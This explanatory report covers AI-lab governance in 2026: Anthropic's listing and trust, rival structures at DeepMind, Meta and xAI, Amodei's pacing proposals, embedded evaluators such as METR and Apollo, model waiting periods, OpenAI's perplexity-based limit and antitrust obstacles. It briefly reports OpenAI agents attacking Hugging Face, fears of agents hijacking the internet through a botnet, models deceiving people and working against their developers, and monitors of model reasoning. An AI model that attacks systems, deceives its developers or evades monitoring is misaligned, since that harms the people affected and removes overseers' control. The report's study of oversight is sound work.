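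They will find the share price harder to ignore because the staff own so much stock. The listing made millionaires of thousands of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. Insiders usually have to wait several months before they can sell, but after that employees can sell shares on any trading day. Those who want to criticise the company no longer have to fear being shut out of its next private share sale. Rich employees can also afford to leave. The economist Shai Bernstein found in a 2015 study that inventors were more likely to leave companies that went public than similar companies that had cancelled their listings. At Anthropic, the people who leave could include some of its most careful researchers.

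Shareholders can also sue a company that misleads them, even if it is a public benefit corporation. Suppose Anthropic tells investors that its monitoring reliably catches misbehaving agents, while an internal report says it misses a tenth of them. If an accident then reveals the problem and the shares fall, investors could sue for their losses. This risk gives directors a financial reason to check safety claims before publishing them. It also gives lawyers a reason to make those claims vaguer, and employees a reason not to write down their doubts.

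Mandatory disclosure still gives outsiders information they couldn't get before. Anthropic published its share structure, cloud contracts and risks because securities law required it to. It has not published the trust agreement, which matters more for safety than most of what the prospectus contains.

Anthropic can also skip some of Nasdaq's rules because it is a "controlled company", meaning that a single holder, in this case the trust, can elect most of its directors. The Standard reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its executives, on its nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise consist of independent directors.

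When the founders leave, the Class F share will lapse and the employees' Class E shares will expire with it, leaving the trust's Class T share. The board will then split into three groups elected in different years, which makes a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. He doubts this will happen before the period Anthropic considers most dangerous, so the trust will probably lack that control during that period.

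### How DeepMind tried to become independent

DeepMind, a London laboratory, wanted outside control over its technology long before Anthropic existed. When Google bought it in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board and a ban on military uses. Google never named the board's members, and there is no public record of any decision they made.

The founders then spent years negotiating for more legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that they wanted a structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought a single company should not control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. DeepMind depended on Google for money and computing power, and Google had little reason to pay for research it might not be able to use.

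In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, took charge of the combined group, Google DeepMind, and gained far more resources. But the group now builds the models behind Google's products, and Hassabis answers to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Alphabet's directors could overrule both men. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, together hold just over half the shareholder votes, so they can replace the directors.

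Google announced its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026 and at first restricted who could use it. About a month later, Mowshowitz still described it as in an evaluation period. Google's management chose to restrict access, and no trust or foundation could have imposed or reversed that decision. Hassabis would need Alphabet's agreement to join the kind of industry-wide pause he has said he would support.

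### Meta and xAI

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, owns less than a seventh of the company but controls about 60 percent of the votes, through shares that carry ten votes each. Most of Meta's outside shareholders have voted several times to end these special voting rights, but the proposals have failed every time. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* mentions Zuckerberg as a precedent for Anthropic's plan.

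In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over concerns about safety and security. He had the final say, so nobody could have forced him to release it. The delay is the best argument for founder control, because a chief executive who can't lose his job is freer to disappoint investors. But that control also means nobody at Meta could have stopped him if he had decided to release the model early.

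Meta is also an ordinary corporation. In 2024 a Delaware judge dismissed a suit by a shareholder who argued that Meta's directors should consider the damage the company might do to the rest of the economy, and so to its investors' other holdings. The judge held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as owners of that one company. Under this rule, a risk that falls mostly on outsiders counts for much less than at a public benefit corporation.

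Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation. By May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its public mission, xAI had given up that status without announcing it. CNBC found out more than a year later. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. Musk controls SpaceX through his shareholder votes.

xAI is not publicly known to have delayed a frontier model for safety reasons. Its clearest restriction came in January 2026, after users of its chatbot Grok created sexualised images of real women and of children. The company first limited image generation on its social network X to paying customers and then blocked some edits of real people. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had cut off access to Grok, and British and Californian authorities were investigating. No one inside the company had the power to overrule Musk, so the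 pressure to act came from governments.

### Whether a guardian has ever overruled a chief executive

Sceptics of special governance structures say that none is known to have overruled an AI company's chief executive on safety and survived, and the record supports them. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman partly because they didn't trust what he told them about safety reviews, and most of them lost their seats within days. OpenAI's foundation has a committee that can halt a release, but it is not known to have done so against management's wishes. DeepMind's ethics board left no known record of its work. Anthropic's board consulted the trust before dropping the company's pause pledge in February 2026, and the trustees made no public objection.

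Bodies set up to protect a company's mission have lost to its owners in other industries too. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave an independent board authority over the brand's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, with that board's support, that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. A year later Unilever sold the Israeli business to the company that already made the ice cream there, and sales continued. Unilever could do this because it owned the assets, even though the board formally kept its authority.

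Some guardians have won such disputes, though. A charitable foundation holds about three quarters of the votes in the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. In October 2025 the chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation, whose own chairman took over the board. The company kept running, but the foundation did not have to ask staff and investors for a sacrifice, because it wanted faster change at a company losing ground to a rival.

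The independent Oversight Board that Meta set up in 2020 is another partial counterexample. It can overturn the company's decisions about individual posts and has often done so. But reversing a decision about one post costs Meta almost nothing, and on general policies the board can only advise. Guardians seem to do well when their decisions cost the company little or make it money, whereas delaying a frontier model is expensive.

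The objection may still be too harsh on the trust, which could be effective without ever overruling anyone in public. If Amodei expected the trust's directors to block a reckless release, he wouldn't propose it, and outsiders would see no conflict. They would also see no conflict if the trustees approved whatever he wanted. The public evidence so far fits both possibilities.

Most of the known delays came from management. Zuckerberg held back Muse, OpenAI's managers announced its pauses, and Anthropic presented its six-week training delay in November as its own decision. These companies have very different structures, so a short delay doesn't seem to require a special one. Such a structure would matter if a chief executive wanted to go ahead and somebody else thought it too dangerous. No such dispute has become public since 2023.

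Fried expects the pressure on these structures to continue. He told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to go public at a good price, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change their agreement. Anthropic has already gone public with its trust in place, so it no longer has that reason to weaken the trust. The trustees can also disagree without dismissing anyone, by refusing to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on the danger from rivals' models.

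## Rivals try to slow down together, September to December 2026

Anthropic's trust can restrain only Anthropic, and the company had argued in February 2026 that a careful developer achieves little by stopping alone. On 12 September its chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that all the leading developers limit how fast their models become more capable, so that safety work can keep up. Under this approach, called pacing, companies would keep training models but would take longer to make them safe and would let outsiders confirm that they had.

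### What the extra time is for

Amodei had two new worries. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. And OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

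Amodei had seen little point in a pause when others proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then had little ability to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The models of 2026 misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He thinks an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk, and that the public needs the time to decide how to use AI.

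He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
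- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That is a sensible place to start, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep to a common pace only if they find out quickly when one of them speeds up.

### Who agreed, and what the White House wanted

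Altman agreed the same day and pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, the most specific promise from any supporter. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also lists Google DeepMind as a supporter, and Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump as opponents. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's plan allowed new models, so Google broke no promise, but it didn't visibly slow down either.

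Trump responded within two days that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, Axios reported. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump also vowed that day never to "stifle" AI.

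The accord's reported terms cover how companies check their models and set no limit on speed, so Huang could sign it and still oppose a slowdown. The accord partly supported Amodei's first step but did not support his second.

### METR's team at Anthropic

METR, which had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, was the first to get employee-like access. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues working on alignment.

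Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can demand that METR remove certain narrow kinds of information, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. CNA reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

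Anthropic will give other evaluators less freedom than METR, the only one in the highest of three tiers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August Risk Report and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and won't need permission.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to have no stake in the company and no financial dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR nearly meets that standard. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect.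 Anthropic chose METR and could presumably decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank can't choose its examiner.

Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator may work for several rivals, and METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

METR has already shown that it is willing to contradict Anthropic, its host. On 5 November, two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It also found that Anthropic's public Risk Report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". These findings came from a separate project that began before Amodei's pledge, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown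 Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the evidence because the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other companies how to go faster, so readers can't fully check METR's conclusions.

### The narrower programme at OpenAI

OpenAI signed AI safety agreements with four organisations on 16 November and presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. California had just sued the company, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

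METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models while they train, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims, including that training hasn't rewarded models for working against their developers and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

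| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Different for each, and limited to what its task requires |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Apollo has a list of approved employees, and must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
| What they can't see | Customer data, legally privileged documents and usually model architecture | Internal Slack messages, and anything OpenAI withholds from Apollo on technical, security or intellectual property grounds |
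| Publication | No veto, but narrow redactions that METR can dispute | Allowed after OpenAI removes confidential information |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had fired that autumn, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back.

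These limits could matter a great deal because the warnings before the Hugging Face attack were scattered across several OpenAI teams. An assessor who reads selected documents and talks to approved staff could easily miss future warnings. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to meet other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

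### The race to the top

OpenAI's programme tests an idea behind Anthropic's whole strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defines a "race to the top" as showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using market forces to spread it. He often does this through hiring, by asking recruits who accepted a job because of such a practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

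Mowshowitz likes the method but thinks it could mislead rivals about what matters to recruits, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name whichever practice they think the company wants to hear about. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz's larger complaint is that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race for superintelligence as well as one for safer practices, and he doesn't think the practices are good enough to justify the race for superintelligence.

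Anthropic's example of embedding outside evaluators did spread. Within hours, OpenAI promised to match it, and within about two months it had signed agreements, though no law required it to. OpenAI also called its evaluators embedded, but gave them less access than Anthropic did. Recruits and customers can easily see whether a company has outside evaluators, but few will compare the rules on redaction, so a rival can get much of the credit with a weaker version.

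### A waiting period for new models

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He wanted Congress to pass a law based on five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit that ruled out full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing frontier development. It would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. A government agency would set capability thresholds and could block a model that crossed one without matching safeguards. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and injured people would keep their right to sue.

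Anthropic had recently taken a different position in private. In October Politico reported that the company had been pitching a draft bill in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the full text leaked, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state laws. The November essay is a clear improvement, but it doesn't commit Anthropic's lobbyists to anything.

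The speed limit is the newest of the five ideas. In full recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to do this and that no company should attempt it. He compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, which would give people time to study the new model. An agency could extend the wait.

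Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety research. How much either wait would slow a company depends on how often it finishes a new model. METR reported that Anthropic completed three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every six weeks. At that rate, a 14-day wait would barely interrupt the use of AI to develop new models, since researchers would have to rely on the previous model for about a third of the time. With a 90-day wait, a model finished in July could not be used to build others until October, when two newer ones might already exist, so researchers would be working with models a generation or two behind the latest.

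Amodei also announced that Anthropic had put general releases of new frontier models on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker, though Tech Trenches describes the hold as covering only some newer models. Anthropic also moved a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, as one reader of the essay points out in the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The reassignments may outlast the delay, because the researchers can't all switch back in January.

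### How much restraint the training delay shows

The measure that made headlines was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model. Amodei said the company would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

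Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, the delay uses up nearly half of it. But the delay looks smaller beside METR's finding. Even if all progress at Anthropic stopped for six weeks of the year, at twice the old speed the company would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it once did in 92. A delay in pretraining also stops much less than all progress, since staff can keep improving existing models.

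Outsiders can't confirm even the six-week pause. Nobody outside Anthropic is known to have seen the original November date, and the company alone will decide when it is ready to start. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving to the next stage as usual. Another replied that faking a pause would be so egregious that some employee would expose it. That is plausible, but the employee would have to know the original plan and be willing to risk their job.

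The prospectus is better evidence of the delay. In it, Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month", as the blog Tech Trenches found. The blog's author is hostile to the company but accepts that something was delayed, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The date also shows that Anthropic made the decision before its listing, when it still had to persuade investors to buy. Five weeks after telling investors, it presented the delay to the public as leadership on safety.

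Anthropic kept releasing products in the meantime. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. The progress the company gave up would mostly have gone into products sold after that autumn.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, but the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy, and investors could already have read about the delay in the prospectus a month earlier.

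Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos is stronger evidence of restraint. The company held the model back from the public from February to June 2026 because it considered its capabilities too dangerous. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Customers could see that they couldn't buy the model, and four months is much longer than six weeks. Even so, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, and a company can still use a model in its own research while keeping it from customers.

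### OpenAI's proposal to limit capability

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a capability level that none will exceed until they can better understand and monitor AI. He wants to measure that level partly by perplexity.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it always gave the correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each correct token. That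 average is called the log-perplexity.

OpenAI published years of its own scores, measured on its internal code. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, they work out as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
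| Next stage | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown new abilities |

The differences look tiny, and nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score. Pachocki thinks this is a reason to track perplexity, since developers may not be testing for the next unexpected ability. He also thinks AI could produce a rush of improvements in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

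He acknowledges the measure's weaknesses. Companies use different data, so their scores aren't directly comparable, and perplexity leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although almost three years separate them. A limit on perplexity alone would have done little to slow OpenAI's progress in that period, because most of it came from training after pretraining. Developers who reached the limit could put their computing power into reinforcement learning instead. Pachocki wants to use other measurements as well, but hasn't said which.

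On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed evolving limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and wanted developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future. Unlike OpenAI's Charter, which committed it to stand aside for a rival, this plan would have all the rivals accept the same limits and keep competing below them.

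OpenAI's plan is stricter than Amodei's in principle. A waiting period normally ends after a fixed time even if nobody has learned anything, while Pachocki's limit would stay in place until developers had achieved something specific, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. But Amodei gives specific numbers of days, and OpenAI hasn't named a limit. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters as noting that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Anthropic has also started a small version of its proposal without waiting for anyone else. So far OpenAI has contributed its data, which was a sacrifice because the data is useful to competitors.

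### Why rivals can't simply agree

Altman and Amodei would risk breaking American antitrust law if they privately agreed to slow down. The law has banned agreements that unreasonably restrain trade since 1890, and courts treat a deal between competitors to limit output as one of the worst kinds. Executives can go to prison for it, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Amodei acknowledged in September that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

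Good intentions are a poor defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the law does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. Regulators have also acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required.

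A court might treat AI developers differently from those carmakers, because the developers would be slowing down the part of their products that makes them dangerous, not technology that makes them safer. But no general counsel wants their company to be the test case. Agreeing on common methods for testing models is fairly safe legally, because standards can help customers and leave companies free to compete. A promise by every developer not to go below a certain perplexity looks much more like a limit on what they sell.

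Companies have some lawful options already. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and they can lobby for a law together. Further remedies would need the government:

- Congress could impose the limit itself, as Amodei proposes, so that companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.
- It could also exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law.
- The Justice Department can review a planned agreement and state that it doesn't intend to sue, though this wouldn't bind private plaintiffs.
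- Under the Defense Production Act, the government can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and give them a legal defence, as it did for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

All of these depend on officials who want a slowdown, and the president has said he doesn't. Lotz noted that the balance of power in Washington would soon shift and that calls for restrictions were growing. But when Amodei published his essay, the speed limit had no bill text or sponsor, according to Tech Trenches.

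### Objections to pacing

Many critics think the leading companies want rules that will protect them from competition. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that only companies with armies of lawyers can afford such rules and that those companies would end up writing them. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei's proposed law would apply only near the frontier, so a firm like Argil would be exempt. A waiting period would also hurt the leader at least as much as anyone else, because the leader would be delaying the best model. But a new company that reached the frontier would have to pay for audits and evaluators from a much smaller budget than Anthropic's. Le Pogam's point about officials is also good, and Anthropic has reason to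 take it seriously after its fight with the Pentagon.

The second worry is that China will use the time to catch up. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead. He thinks the United States can accept this if it also restricts exports of advanced chips, and he supports talks with Beijing, which had agreed in September to a channel for reporting AI incidents. Part of the delay also helps protect the lead directly, because an American company gains very little by building a model sooner if Chinese spies can steal its weights. These arguments are weaker for repeated delays, since four in a year could use up about half of even a 12-month lead.

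Others think these steps are far too small. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab, and more than a hundred people protested in San Francisco. At Davos in January, Amodei had come close to saying he would support a pause that included everyone. By November he was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he believes careful companies can build it safely, though he gave little evidence for that belief. Mowshowitz wants him to say plainly whether he would support such a pause if everyone joined it.

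Amodei agrees with the objection that companies shouldn't set the pace. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But until a legislature acts, Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work during its 14-day waiting period, and OpenAI decides what its assessors may see. Tech Trenches suggests that Anthropic could, without any new law, publish a log of every job that used a new model during the waiting period. METR's six employees at Anthropic could check the log, and OpenAI would then have a more demanding standard to match.
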